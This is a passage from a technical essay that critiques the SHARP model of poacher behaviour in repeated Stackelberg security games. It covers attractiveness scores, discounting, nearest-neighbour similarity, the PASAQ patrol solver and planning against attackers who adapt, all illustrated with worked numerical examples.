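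This makes the score very noisy. The poaching game averaged fewer than two attacks per cell per round. Kar and colleagues mention that a profile shared by several cells can have both successes and failures in a round, because one cell may have a ranger while another has none. If all players face the same random assignment of rangers, a profile that belongs to a single cell always scores 1 or −1, depending on whether that cell has a ranger.

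With enough laboratory data, the vulnerability score would be almost redundant, because it would mostly reflect coverage, which P-SUQR already includes. Attacks fail with probability x, the coverage, so the expected score is (1 − x) − x = 1 − 2x. A profile with coverage of 0.25 should average 0.5, and one with coverage of 0.75 should average −0.5. In the short run the score also reflects luck, and the model assumes that attackers respond to that luck. The score could be more informative in a park, because rangers may be easier to avoid in some places than their coverage suggests.

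### Adding the score to the forecast

SHARP multiplies each part of P-SUQR's utility by a factor that depends on attractiveness:

SHARP utility = (1 − dA)·ω₁f(x) + (1 + dA)·ω₂φ + (1 + dA)·ω₃P + (1 − dA)·ω₄D

The model calculates attack probabilities from this utility in the same way as SUQR. The discounting parameter d starts low and rises as attackers are exposed to more of the attack surface. If d or A is zero, the formula reduces to P-SUQR.

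Patrol coverage and distance deter poachers, so both have negative weights. After a string of successes, A is positive, which shrinks these two terms and enlarges the term for animals. Kar and colleagues interpret this as a change in perception, in which a poacher who has done well in a certain kind of place sees the patrols and the walk as less of an obstacle and the animals as a bigger prize. After failures, A is negative and these effects reverse.

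Their example is the corner cell, which has coverage of 0.25, two animals, a penalty of −1 and a distance of 4. With δ = 2.2 and γ = 2.4, the curve gives a perceived coverage of 0.136. The weights are −3 for coverage, 0.9 for animals, −0.3 for the penalty and −0.5 for distance, and d is 0.25.

| Term | No memory (A = 0) | All attacks succeeded (A = 1) | All attacks failed (A = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
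| Coverage | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.51 |
| Animals | 1.80 | 2.25 | 1.35 |
| Penalty | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Distance | −2.00 | −1.50 | −2.50 |
| Utility | −0.31 | 0.82 | −1.44 |

(Kar and colleagues print −0.29 and 0.855 for the first two totals, a small difference that does not affect the argument. They do not work out the case of failure.)

If attackers could choose only between the corner cell and a cell with a utility of −0.31 and no history, half of all attacks would fall on the corner cell if the attackers had no memory of past outcomes. That share would rise to 76% after a success there and drop to 24% after a failure.

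Every row in the table moves upwards after success, including the negative ones, which move closer to zero. The total change is therefore dA times the sum of the sizes of the four terms:

change = dA × (|ω₁f(x)| + |ω₂φ| + |ω₃P| + |ω₄D|)

In the example, this is 0.25 × (0.41 + 1.80 + 0.30 + 2.00), or about 1.13. So the effect of a given record depends on how large the cell's features are, and some consequences of this are more believable than others.

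It seems reasonable that success in a cell with many animals would have a bigger effect than success in a cell with few, and the metro game showed a similar pattern.

More surprisingly, success has a larger effect at distant cells. If the corner cell were at a distance of 1 instead of 4, the change after success would be 0.75 instead of 1.13, so success would multiply the odds of an attack by 2.1 instead of 3.1. Perhaps success encourages people more after a long trip, and failure discourages them more, but the experiments give no direct evidence for either.

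The same applies to patrols. If the corner cell had 75% coverage, a success there would multiply the odds by nearly 6. A poacher who gets away with an attack in a heavily patrolled cell may conclude that the rangers are incompetent, or that he was lucky and shouldn't try it again.

The change also depends on the point from which distance is measured. Moving that point back to a village three units farther away would add three to every distance. In P-SUQR this would not affect the predictions, because it lowers every cell's utility by the same amount. In SHARP it would increase the change after success by 0.25 × 0.5 × 3, or 0.375, for every cell with a perfect record. I can see no behavioural reason for this, and the choice of starting point is arbitrary in a park surrounded by many villages.

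### How large the effect of memory is

Kar and colleagues fit the weights and the curve as if attackers had no memory, then apply the factors (1 − dA) and (1 + dA). They separated these steps to keep both the model and the fitting simple, so the fitting does not determine how strongly attackers respond to past successes and failures.

Under SHARP's formula, the odds of an attack in the corner cell are 9.5 times as high after complete success as after complete failure. In the metro game, the two memory weights fitted to people's behaviour imply that a success makes the odds of staying about 3 times as high as a failure does. The comparison is rough because the games and choices differ, and because an attractiveness of exactly 1 or −1 becomes less likely as attacks accumulate.

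The gap widens as d rises, and d reaches 1 by the end of the fourth round of a five-round experiment. For the same corner cell and weights, the odds after complete success would then be more than 8,000 times those after complete failure. Even with attractiveness of 0.5 and −0.5, the ratio would be about 90. A defender who relied on such a forecast would practically ignore the cells where attacks had failed.

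Fitting the weights separately can also count the same behaviour twice. Successes are most common where coverage is low. If players return to these cells because they succeeded there, a fit without memory will attribute their return to the low coverage and make the weight on coverage more negative. SHARP then adds a bonus for the same successes. This can affect every round except the first, when players have no history yet.

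A simpler approach would be to add a single term, ω₅A, to P-SUQR's utility and fit its weight along with the others. The further analysis of the metro game used a similar approach. The fitted weight would give the size of the effect, and a weight near zero would show that memory was not helping. The new term would not depend on the distance to the cell or on where the measurement started.

Estimating more weights from early data is risky, though, and the curve is already harder to fit than SUQR. For a fixed curve, the likelihood still has a single peak, but it may have several when δ and γ are also estimated. Kar and colleagues therefore choose all six parameters by testing them on repeated random splits of the data.

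In *Learning Bounded Rationality Models of the Adversary in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, a workshop version of the study, Kar, Fang and colleagues tried another method for estimating the weights. They started with a list of candidate weight vectors and used Bayes' rule to raise the probability of those that had predicted the observed attacks well. A version that allows for different kinds of attacker predicted second-round attacks significantly better than maximum likelihood on four of six data sets, and about equally well in other rounds. This improves the forecast before any adjustment for the attacker's memory, and could help in the rounds when data are scarcest.

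### A weight the data could not determine

A different problem is that the penalty term is positive, because its weight (−0.3) and the penalty (−1) are both negative, so in the model a fine makes a cell more appealing. Kar and colleagues list the negative weight among their findings and use it to explain why the penalty term should grow after success.

According to the workshop paper, the penalty was the same in every cell. A constant term cancels out in SUQR and P-SUQR, so the players' choices could not determine its weight. Yet the weight is 0.3 or −0.3 in all four fits that Kar and colleagues print, twice each. Weights estimated from data would be very unlikely to match in size like this, so the 0.3 may come from a starting value or limit in the fitting program.

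This does no harm in P-SUQR, where the penalty term cancels. In SHARP the term does not cancel, because its factor (1 + dA) varies with each cell's record. This leaves a bonus of 0.3 × dA for success, or 0.075 in the example. That is a small part of the total of 1.13, but it depends on a number that the experiment could not measure.

The sign of the penalty's weight would matter more in a game where penalties differed between cells. Nguyen and colleagues found a positive weight in their game, which means that heavy fines deter attackers. With a positive weight, SHARP's formula would make a fine seem worse after a success and milder after a failure, the reverse of the intended effect. Giving the penalty the factor (1 − dA), like the other costs, would correct this when SHARP is used with realistic fines.

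### One memory for all attackers

The laboratory percentages behind SHARP describe how individuals responded to their own successes and failures, but SHARP combines everyone's results into one score and applies it to all attackers.

If five players succeed at a profile and five fail, its vulnerability is zero and the model predicts no effect of memory, even though the players who succeeded may want to attack it again and those who failed may want to avoid it. If one player succeeds at an otherwise untouched profile, its vulnerability is 1, and the model predicts that dozens of players who had no part in that attack are more likely to attack there.

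Pooling may be more realistic in a park, because poachers from the same village can tell one another where snares caught something and where rangers removed them. One man's success could then bring others to the same kind of place. Pooling also suits the records that rangers have. But the online experiment is not evidence that news of success spreads, because individuals played for their own bonuses.

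SHARP also gives every past round equal weight, however old. A profile where attacks failed in the first two rounds and succeeded in the next two therefore has an attractiveness of zero, and so does one with the opposite history. Most people would expect a poacher to prefer the first, as instance-based learning would predict. However, equal weights make a single unlucky draw matter less as the rounds go on. With only one or two attacks per cell, that stability could be more useful than a realistic model of memory.

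### Reinforcement learning as an alternative

The extended 2016 study, *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games*, also tested a more traditional model of learning from results, a popular reinforcement learning model adapted from games in which both sides move at once. This model performed poorly compared with SHARP.

In reinforcement learning, people repeat actions that have paid off. A basic version keeps a value for each cell and, after every attack, moves it part of the way towards the payoff:

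new value = old value + α × (payoff − old value)

With α = 0.3 and a starting value of zero, a poacher who takes 5 animals raises the cell's value to 1.5. If he then loses 1 to a fine, the value falls to 1.5 + 0.3 × (−1 − 1.5) = 0.75. The cells with the highest values attract the most attacks. Recent results count for more than old ones. A large catch also counts for more than a small one, whereas vulnerability counts large and small catches alike as successes.

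This basic kind of learner ignores the map and has to discover from his own attacks which cells are rich and which are well guarded, even when the screen shows both. If he attacks one cell per round for five rounds, he can try at most five of the 25. When the defender changes the coverage, he keeps his old values until new attacks correct them. SHARP starts with the animals, the distance and the current coverage, and uses past results only to adjust the forecast. This gives it an advantage in a game that displays all this information, so the result does not show that SHARP models memory better.

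People may learn about the defender as well as about their payoffs. *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition* describes neuroscience research suggesting that people both repeat actions that were rewarded and update their beliefs about what an action will lead to. A poacher whose snares disappear may dislike the place because he lost them there, or he may conclude that rangers patrol it often. Either would keep him away next month, and SHARP does not distinguish between them. But if he learned that the rangers had moved elsewhere, he would return at once if he had stayed away because of the patrols, whereas he might stay away for some time if he had come to dislike the place.

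## Places the attacker has not met: similarity and discounting

SHARP's attractiveness score is based on a record of past attacks, but each new patrol plan creates target profiles that have no such record. In the poaching game this happened from the second round onwards, when the defender moved away from Maximin and changed the cells' coverage. Kar and colleagues fill the gaps with the records of similar profiles, and they give past attacks less weight while there is little evidence.

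### Why the first round reveals so little

Kar and colleagues gave the defender the same reward for a catch in every cell, so maximin coverage depended only on the number of animals in a cell. In the first round, players therefore saw each animal density at only one level of coverage. Their choices showed how they felt about two animals at 25% coverage, but not at 60% or zero.

Another forty players would have faced the same combinations, so their attacks could not have filled these gaps.

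Sinha and colleagues analyse this problem using "probably approximately correct" learning, a theory of how many examples a learner needs to be, with high probability, almost as accurate as the best model of its type. For SUQR, the number of attacks needed grows roughly as T log T, where T is the number of targets. A park of 2,500 cells would therefore need about 240 times as many attacks as the 25-cell game.

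But the guarantee covers only patrol strategies drawn from the same distribution as those in the data. A defender with enough data on attacks against Maximin can forecast further attacks against it, but the guarantee no longer applies once the defender uses the forecast to choose a better strategy. Sinha and colleagues use this to explain why, in earlier work, models that predicted attacks well sometimes led to poor patrols.

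Kar and colleagues tracked exposure in the poaching game by dividing the coverage scale into ten intervals and counting the distinct coverages that players had seen in each. On the layout with animals in the centre, players saw coverages from more intervals, and more coverages within them, in rounds three to five. The defender's results with P-SUQR improved significantly in rounds four and five.

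The timing fits their explanation, but the count is cumulative, so it could not have fallen. Each round also added about 40 attacks, and more data of any kind might have helped.

Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues (2016), in *Three Strategies to Success*, came closer to separating the effect of variety from that of quantity. They took eight sets of games from the poaching experiments, each with five defender strategies. For each set, they fitted one model to attacks on the three most different strategies and another to attacks on the three most similar. The model fitted to the most different strategies predicted attacks better in seven of the eight sets. The same comparison on the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues gave the same result in 19 of 22 games.

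If variety made no difference, seven or more wins out of eight would happen by chance about 4% of the time. Haghtalab and colleagues ran no significance tests because they had limited data, and they scored each model on all five strategies, including the three it had been fitted to. Still, the win count is better evidence for the exposure problem than the timing of P-SUQR's recovery is.

### Borrowing from similar places

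If attackers did not meet a profile in a given round, SHARP estimates its vulnerability from the k most similar profiles that they did meet. Kar and colleagues use k = 5 and give closer neighbours more weight:

V = Σᵢ θᵢVᵢ / Σᵢ θᵢ, with θᵢ = 1/sᵢ²

Here Vᵢ is the vulnerability of neighbour i in that round, and sᵢ is that neighbour's Euclidean distance from the new profile on the attack surface. A neighbour twice as far away has a quarter of the weight.

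For example, take three neighbours instead of five, at distances of 1, 2 and 2, with vulnerabilities of 1, −1 and 0. Their weights are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, so the estimate is

(1 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0) / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.5

A plain average would be 0. The new profile gets a positive score because attacks succeeded at its closest neighbour.

Kar and colleagues justify the rule by what psychologists call the spillover effect. In their account, an attacker assumes that an unfamiliar place is like similar places he already knows. A poacher who keeps losing snares at one waterhole may avoid even waterholes he has never tried.

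This is plausible, but the experiment provides little direct evidence for it. Winners returned to similar profiles more often than losers did, but many winners may have gone back to the same cell. Players who moved to a different cell would provide the best evidence of spillover, but the published percentages do not separate them from the rest.

The rule matters because even a one-point change in coverage gives a cell a new profile. Suppose the corner cell with two animals had coverage of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.30 in the first three rounds, and the defender is considering 0.35 for the fourth. Unless another cell has had the same profile, attackers have never met this one, and all three vulnerabilities in its average come from neighbours.

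If the defender instead leaves the coverage at 0.30, one value can come from attacks on that exact profile, but the other two still come from neighbours. So unless the defender repeats old coverages, most of SHARP's memory comes from the nearest-neighbour rule.

It also doesn't indicate how reliable an estimate is, even when the profile is far from any that attackers have met. If the three neighbours in the example were at distances of 10, 20 and 20, the estimate would still be 0.5, because only their relative distances matter.

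### How units change which places are similar

In raw units, as in the earlier comparison with the corner cell, adding one animal changes a profile more than tripling coverage does. Kar and colleagues do not mention rescaling in the 2015 paper.

The choice of units can reverse the estimate. Suppose that in round two the corner cell has coverage of 0.25 and every attack there succeeds. Another cell, equally far from the starting point, has three animals and coverage of 0.75, and every attack there fails. For round three, the defender considers raising the corner cell's coverage to 0.75. The table shows the new profile's round-two vulnerability as estimated from these two neighbours, first in raw units and then with the number of animals divided by ten.

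| Units | Distance to the corner cell's old profile | Distance to the well-guarded cell | Estimated vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Animals divided by ten | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.92 |

When the defender triples the corner cell's coverage, the cell keeps most of its good reputation in raw units, but after rescaling it takes on the bad reputation of the well-guarded cell.

The raw version might be more realistic, though by accident. A real poacher probably remembers a particular bend in the river rather than a combination of coverage, animals and distance, and he may go back there before he notices the extra patrols. If so, SHARP would work better with a memory of individual cells, and the attack surface would be an odd way to provide one.

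Raw units also give coverage much less weight, relative to animals, than the players seemed to give it. In one first-round fit, raising a cell's coverage from 25% to 75% reduced its appeal as much as removing about 12 animals would. In raw units, the same change counts as much as a difference of half an animal.

One solution is to multiply each feature by its fitted weight before measuring distances, and to use perceived coverage instead of true coverage. Two profiles would then be similar if attackers cared little about the differences between them. But the weights are fitted to the same limited early data, so the first few similarity estimates could still be poor.

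### Places that attackers saw and left alone

The formula for vulnerability gives 0/0 for a profile that players saw but nobody attacked. Such profiles must have been common. Even if 40 players chose among the 25 cells at random, about five cells would go unattacked, and real players avoided the most heavily guarded cells.

Kar and colleagues apply the nearest-neighbour rule to profiles not "exposed to attacker response", which could include cells that were on the screen but received no attacks. If so, successful attacks on one cell could make SHARP treat a similar cell as more attractive, even though everyone avoided it. Suppose nobody attacks a cell with three animals and 90% coverage, while attacks succeed at a cell with three animals and 40% coverage. The two may be close neighbours in raw units, so SHARP would raise its forecast for the cell with 90% coverage.

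Setting the vulnerability to zero seems safer for a place that no one has attacked. Attackers have no success or failure there to remember, and the fitted weights already reflect that people stayed away. In a park it is harder to know which places these are, because a cell with no recorded attacks may contain snares that rangers have not found.

### The discounting parameter

SHARP controls its trust in all these scores with a single number, the discounting parameter d. At d = 0 the model is simply P-SUQR, and at d = 1 memory has its full effect. Kar and colleagues set

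d = 1 / (N − r)

where N is the total number of rounds and r is the latest round with data. The table gives the values for their five-round experiments and for longer studies.

| Latest round with data | d in a 5-round study | d in a 10-round study | d in a 20-round study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

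The formula for d only counts rounds, although Kar and colleagues describe d as based on how much of the attack surface attackers have met. If a defender repeated Maximin four times, attackers would meet no new part of the attack surface after the first round, but d would still reach 1. In the experiment, d and exposure happened to rise together.

The formula also requires a known end date. Given the same data after four rounds, a defender would trust memory completely in a five-round study but hardly at all in a 20-round one. A park has no planned last round, so N is unlimited and d stays near zero. SHARP therefore never moves far from P-SUQR. Kar and colleagues suggest that a park may need to restart the game after about a year, or four to five rounds. That would set N, but d would then depend on the planning calendar.

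Exposure would be easy to measure directly. With the ten coverage intervals that Kar and colleagues used for their chart, d could be the share of intervals that attackers have met, so it would be 0.4 after four. This measure would need no end date, and it would stop rising if the defender kept repeating the same patrols. It would still be one number for the whole park, although attackers may have met many intervals near the road and only one in the hills.

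A low d also protects only against errors that come from memory. As the influence of memory falls, the forecast depends more on P-SUQR's weights, which come from the same few profiles. If the first round gives a misleading picture of how people respond to unguarded cells, setting d to zero does not correct it. Memory might even help here, because successes in lightly guarded cells raise the scores of similar cells that the defender is considering leaving unguarded.

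Discounting was useful in the experiment, where SHARP did worse with d fixed at 1. But a defender cautious about the whole model would need to move patrols towards Maximin when there was little evidence, rather than fall back on another model fitted to the same evidence.

### Three sufficiently different strategies

Similarity and discounting are ways to cope with limited exposure. Haghtalab and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, three strategies give a defender enough exposure to avoid the problem.

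They assume that target t's appeal to the attacker is a straight-line function of its coverage, wₜxₜ + cₜ, and that attack probabilities are proportional to the exponential of this appeal. This is more flexible than SUQR, since people can respond more strongly to patrols at one target than at another. If qₜ is the share of attacks on target t, and target n serves as a reference, then

ln(qₜ/qₙ) = (wₜxₜ + cₜ) − (wₙxₙ + cₙ)

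The defender knows the coverages and can estimate the shares, so each strategy gives n − 1 equations, one for every target except the reference. Only differences in appeal matter, so we can set cₙ to zero. This leaves n slopes and n − 1 constants, or 2n − 1 unknowns. Two strategies give 2n − 2 equations, one too few, and three give 3n − 3, which is enough.

SUQR uses the same coverage weight everywhere, so it has only n unknowns, and two different strategies can be enough to estimate them. This is why adding one round of Maximin to the data from the original patrols could distinguish the cautious poacher from the indifferent one in the two-cell park.

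Any two of the three strategies must differ in coverage by at least ν at every target. If we plot the three strategies as points, with the reference target's coverage on one axis and any other target's coverage on the other, the points must also not lie on a straight line. A number λ measures how far the points are from lying on a line, and it equals twice the area of the triangle they form.

The two-cell park fails this condition if the defender always uses all its patrols, because the two coverages then add up to 0.8 every time. Suppose one poacher has a coverage weight of −4 in both cells. A second ignores patrols in the poor cell, has a weight of −8 in the rich cell, and finds the rich cell more appealing to begin with. With suitable constants, the two behave identically whenever the defender uses all its patrols. If budget cuts reduce coverage to 0.2 in both cells, the first makes 88%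 of its attacks in the rich cell and the second 97%. The defender could have told them apart by leaving some patrols unused for one round.

The number of attacks required under each strategy is of the order of

(1/ρ) × (1/(ενλ))² × log(n/η)

Here ε is the permitted error in the estimated appeal of any target, η is the permitted probability of failure, and ρ is the smallest probability of attack on any target. Halving both ν and λ multiplies the requirement by 16. The condition on ρ is necessary because a target that nobody attacks has an observed share of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, much like the 0/0 in SHARP.

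Haghtalab and colleagues also proved that an accurate enough model leads to a nearly optimal plan. If the defender's payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and ε is at most 0.25, the best plan against the fitted model falls short of the true best plan by at most 8ε. This bound guarantees a shortfall of no more than 0.1 when ε is at most 0.0125.

In simulations with 8, 12 and 16 targets, the largest error in any target's attack probability fell to about 2 percentage points with more than 2,000 attacks per strategy. When the researchers drew strategies at random instead of choosing very different ones, the product of λ and ν was roughly a tenth as large, and the error fell much more slowly as attacks accumulated.

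They consider this amount of data realistic because rangers in some areas find more than a thousand snares in a year. At that rate, collecting 2,000 attacks on each of three strategies would take six years, even for a map of at most 16 targets. Snares set by the same few people would also be less informative than the same number of independent choices.

The theorem is harder to apply to the attackers in this field than its title suggests, partly because it assumes that they respond only to current coverage. If they learn from results, their response to the third strategy depends in part on what happened under the first two, and the equations no longer isolate the effect of coverage. The S-shaped curve in P-SUQR also violates the theorem's straight-line assumption. If we knew the curve in advance, we could restore that assumption by using perceived coverage in place of true coverage, but Kar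 and colleagues had to estimate the curve from the attacks.

Without a known curve, the requirements are much stricter. Haghtalab and colleagues extend their result to any function whose slope stays within a limit L, using 2m + 1 strategies, where m = 12L/ε. With L = 4 and ε = 0.5, that means 193 strategies, which would take 16 years at one a month. Fewer might be enough in practice, since the theorem proves only that this number is sufficient. The strategies must also cover certain targets with exactly equal probabilities, a condition that old patrol records are very unlikely to meet.

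Sinha and colleagues studied a similarly flexible model, which assumes only that small changes in coverage produce limited changes in attacks. It needed more data than SUQR, but it better predicted poaching in Queen Elizabeth National Park.

Haghtalab and colleagues acknowledge another drawback of old records, which show where rangers went but not the randomised strategy behind the patrols. Often there was no such strategy. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest treating all the patrols of one winter, for example, as draws from a single strategy, and dividing the records into a few large groups instead of many small ones. Each group would then contain plenty of attacks, but the groups would be useful only if the patrols had really changed between them.

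### Cautious patrols where the forecast is uncertain

A park that cannot experiment with its patrols can still find out where its forecast is unreliable. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) did this with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts the value at a new point mainly from known points nearby. Like the nearest-neighbour rule, the method relies on nearby data, but it also calculates a variance for each prediction, which tends to be larger where there are few data.

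Their model forecasts the chance that rangers will find signs of poaching in a one-kilometre cell for a given amount of patrolling. It uses features such as terrain, roads, animal density and the previous period's patrols, but not the attackers' successes and failures. In Murchison Falls, the forecasts were least certain in the southeast, where rangers had patrolled very little. They also became less certain at high levels of patrol effort, because few cells had received that much. The exposure problem therefore appears in real patrol records. The variance of the forecasts shows which cells and effort levels it affects, whereas SHARP's single d does not.

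The researchers also tried measuring uncertainty by how much many decision trees disagreed. This measure had a correlation of 0.979 with the forecast itself, so it added almost no information about which forecasts to trust. For the Gaussian process, the correlation was −0.198.

To plan patrols, Xu and colleagues reduce each forecast according to its uncertainty. If g is the forecast chance of finding poaching and v is the uncertainty, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the value of patrolling the cell is

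U = g − βgv = g(1 − βv)

The number β, also between 0 and 1, sets the degree of caution. With β = 0 the planner ignores uncertainty.

Xu and colleagues report that this caution increased snare detection by an average of 30%. They computed one set of patrols with caution and one without, then compared their scores on U, the cautious objective, rather than counting snares. Because the cautious patrols maximise U, they cannot score lower than the others, apart from approximation errors. The paper's field trials tested the risk forecasts, not the cautious patrols.

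This measure can be misleading. Suppose a ranger team can visit only one of two cells. The forecast chance of finding poaching is 0.5 in the first cell, with an uncertainty of 0.6, and 0.3 in the second, with an uncertainty of 0.1. With β = 1, the first cell is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and the second is worth 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The cautious planner chooses the second cell and scores 35% higher on this measure, even though the forecasts give the team a 40% lower chance of finding poaching there.

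Caution could still help rangers find more snares. A planner who picks the highest forecasts from thousands of cells will tend to pick some that are high by mistake, and such mistakes are more likely where data are scarce. To test this, a park would have to run patrols planned with and without caution and count the snares found on each.

SHARP could use this kind of variance too. Each profile could have its own d, rather than one d for the whole park. It would be close to 1 where attackers had met many similar profiles and close to 0 where they had met none. Memory would then affect the forecast only for profiles similar to those attackers had met, and nobody would need to know when the last round was.

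Avoiding places with uncertain forecasts also tends to keep those forecasts uncertain. If rangers stay out of the southeast of Murchison Falls because its forecast is uncertain, they collect no data there, and next year's forecast will be no better. Xu and colleagues point out that rangers could instead use the same maps to patrol where data are most needed. The bandit methods cited in *Learning and Planning Under Uncertainty for Green Security* build such exploration into the patrols.

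## Computing patrols against an attacker who adapts

SHARP's patrols include no deliberate exploration. In each round, Kar and colleagues choose the coverage that the model predicts will do best in that round, and the attacks that follow become data for the next. In the poaching game, the cycle runs like this:

1. With no data yet, the defender uses Maximin coverage.
2. The rangers' positions come from a random draw, and the defender records where each attack fell and whether it succeeded.
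3. The defender fits the curve for perceived coverage and the four weights to the attacks so far.
4. The defender works out the vulnerability of each target profile, updates its attractiveness and raises d.
5. The defender solves for the coverage with the best predicted result in the next round, deploys it and returns to step 2.

Successes and failures enter only at step 4. Step 5 is the hardest to compute.

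### Solving for the next coverage

The defender wants to maximise

Σᵢ Uᵈᵢ(x)·qᵢ(x)

where each coverage lies between 0 and 1, and they add up to at most nine, the number of rangers. Uᵈᵢ is the defender's expected utility from an attack on cell i, and qᵢ is the share of attacks that SHARP predicts there. A cell that attracts 10% of attacks and costs the defender 1.5 animals per attack therefore contributes −0.15.

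This problem is non-convex, so a search that keeps making small improvements may get stuck on a mediocre plan when a very different one would be better. The predicted shares are fractions with a common denominator, so extra coverage in one cell changes the share of attacks in every other cell. The S-shaped curve adds to the difficulty because the first few points of coverage deter almost nobody, so the search may not start patrolling a cell where heavy patrolling would be worthwhile.

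Kar and colleagues use an approximate method called PASAQ (Piecewise linear Approximation of optimal Strategy Against Quantal response). Yang, Ordonez and Tambe designed it for attackers who follow plain quantal response (*Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*, 2012). The US Coast Guard has used PASAQ in the port of Boston.

PASAQ starts by guessing how well the defender can do. For a guess r, it checks whether any permitted coverage gives the defender a utility of at least r. Multiplying out the common denominator turns this into a search for a coverage that satisfies

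Σᵢ exp(SUᵢ)·(r − Uᵈᵢ) ≤ 0

Each term now depends on the coverage of a single cell, which makes the problem much easier.

In the two-cell park with the SUQR attacker, the defender's expected loss must lie between 0 and 6 animals. A guess of r = −1.8 means a loss of 1.8 animals. With coverages of 0.74 and 0.06, the rich cell's term is −0.25 and the poor cell's is 0.17. The sum is negative, so the defender can do at least this well. At r = −1.7, no coverage brings the sum down to zero, so the defender can't do that well. Each guess halves the remaining interval, so ten guesses shrink it from 6 animals to about 0.006.

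Each term is still a curve, so PASAQ replaces it with short straight segments. With ten segments, a coverage of 0.37 fills the first three and 70% of the fourth. On-off variables force the segments to fill in order. Otherwise, the solution could include the strong deterrent effect of going from 40% to 50% coverage without using the patrol resources needed to reach 40%. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve.

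In simulations with 50 random games per setting, PASAQ with more than ten segments did almost as well as GOSAQ, another algorithm from the same paper that comes as close as desired to the true optimum when guards can go anywhere. PASAQ also handles restrictions on which places guards can cover together. These restrictions matter in a park because a team cannot patrol both ends on the same morning. PASAQ took less than four minutes on games with 200 targets and 12,000 permitted assignments of guards.

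Yang and colleagues also proved a bound on the error that shrinks to zero as the segments get shorter and the guesses finer. But the constants in this bound grow exponentially with the attacker's payoffs, and can exceed a billion when payoffs are as spread out as those in the simulations. The simulations are therefore a better reason to trust PASAQ than the bound.

GOSAQ's guarantee does not carry over to SHARP because the proof assumes the attacker's utility is linear in coverage, and SHARP's S-shaped curve makes it nonlinear. PASAQ is more flexible because it requires only that each term depend on one cell's coverage.

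### When new coverage changes a cell's reputation

Attractiveness is a property of a target profile, which includes coverage. So a cell's attractiveness should change as the solver tries different coverages for it.

Kar and colleagues do not say how they handle this, only that they use PASAQ because it is efficient and nearly optimal. They introduce the nearest-neighbour rule partly because they need scores for new profiles to find the best patrols, which suggests that they recalculate attractiveness for every coverage they consider. But they might have kept each cell's old score fixed while solving.

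The choice can matter a lot. In the earlier example, every attack on the corner cell succeeded at a coverage of 0.25, and the defender was considering 0.75. The table uses the same weights as before, with d = 0.25, and treats that one round as the whole record.

| Treatment of attractiveness | Attractiveness at 0.75 coverage | SHARP utility |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old score | 1.00 | −1.05 |
| Recalculate in raw units | 0.60 | −1.76 |
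| Recalculate with animals divided by ten | −0.92 | −4.42 |

Keeping the old score gives attack odds twice as high as recalculating it in raw units and 29 times as high as recalculating it in the other units.

If the defender recalculates a cell's score, extra patrols can turn it from good to bad before any poacher has lost a snare there. Keeping the old score is more realistic if poachers remember particular places rather than kinds of place.

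PASAQ could handle recalculated scores, because past records are fixed and a cell's new score depends only on its own coverage. The defender could compute the score at the end of every segment. However, the score can jump when a small change in coverage changes the five nearest neighbours, and a straight segment would replace that jump with a gradual change. PASAQ's accuracy proof does not cover such jumps.

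### Three versions of the second-round patrol

To show what each part of SHARP contributes, Kar and colleagues computed three sets of second-round patrols from the same first-round attacks on the layout with animals in the centre. One used discounting but not attractiveness, one used attractiveness but not discounting (d = 1), and one used both.

The version without attractiveness left several cells that contained animals completely unprotected, so attackers could easily exploit it. Kar and colleagues consider the version without discounting more robust, which they attribute to its memory of outcomes and its use of similar profiles. They consider the full model's patrols the best of the three.

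Without attractiveness, SHARP is the same as P-SUQR, so the comparison is between d = 0, d = 1 and d = 0.25, the value SHARP uses after one round.

The fitted weights suggest why P-SUQR left gaps in patrol coverage. One extra unit of distance deterred players about as much as having 4.3 fewer animals in a cell, so the model predicted very few attacks in distant cells, and guarding them seemed to bring little benefit. For example, suppose two unguarded cells have two animals each. One is at a distance of 1 and has an attractiveness of 0, and the other is at a distance of 4 and has an attractiveness of 1.

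| Version | Value of d | Predicted attacks on the distant cell for each attack on the near one |
|---|---|---|
| No attractiveness | 0 | 0.08 |
| Full SHARP | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| No discounting | 1 | 4.6 |

With d = 0.25, the distant cell gets enough predicted attacks to be worth some protection. With d = 1, a single round of successes gives it far more predicted attacks than the near cell, and the defender may remove the near cell's patrols to guard it. The larger effect of success at distant cells, which seemed odd earlier, is useful here because it draws patrols back to places that patrols planned with P-SUQR would abandon.

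### Beyond the next round

Step 5 optimises patrols only for the next round, but those patrols also affect which attacks succeed and therefore what attackers remember later. Leaving a cell open may do little harm this month, but a run of successes there could draw more poachers next month. The optimisation leaves out this later harm, as well as any improvement in later forecasts from seeing how attackers respond to new profiles.

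*Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* reports that SHARP's patrols keep adapting to attackers' successes and failures, while P-SUQR's converge to one strategy. But a SHARP defender changes patrols only after attackers have succeeded. To plan these changes in advance, the defender needs to know how today's patrol will affect later attacks.

### Attackers who respond to old patrols

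Fang and colleagues built a model for this kind of planning. Their attackers do not know the current coverage exactly, and act on a weighted average of recent patrol strategies:

ηₜ = α₀xₜ + α₁xₜ₋₁ + … + α_Γxₜ₋Γ

Here xₜ is the coverage in round t, ηₜ is what attackers believe the coverage to be, and Γ is the number of past rounds they remember. The weights α sum to 1. Attackers choose targets by SUQR, using believed coverage in place of true coverage. If α₀ = 1, they know the current strategy perfectly, as in a standard Stackelberg game. If α₀ = 0 and Γ = 1, they respond only to the previous round.

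Fang and colleagues give an example with one ranger and two equally valuable areas. Last year she split her time evenly between them, which is the best she can do in any single round against poachers who know her strategy. If she continues, she catches 50% of the snares. She can do better if poachers update their beliefs every two weeks and respond only to her patrols in the previous two weeks. She spends the first half of January entirely in one area. Poachers still expect an even split, so she catches half their snares. In the second half, they move to the area she left open, but she moves there too and catches all of them. Her average for the month is 75%.

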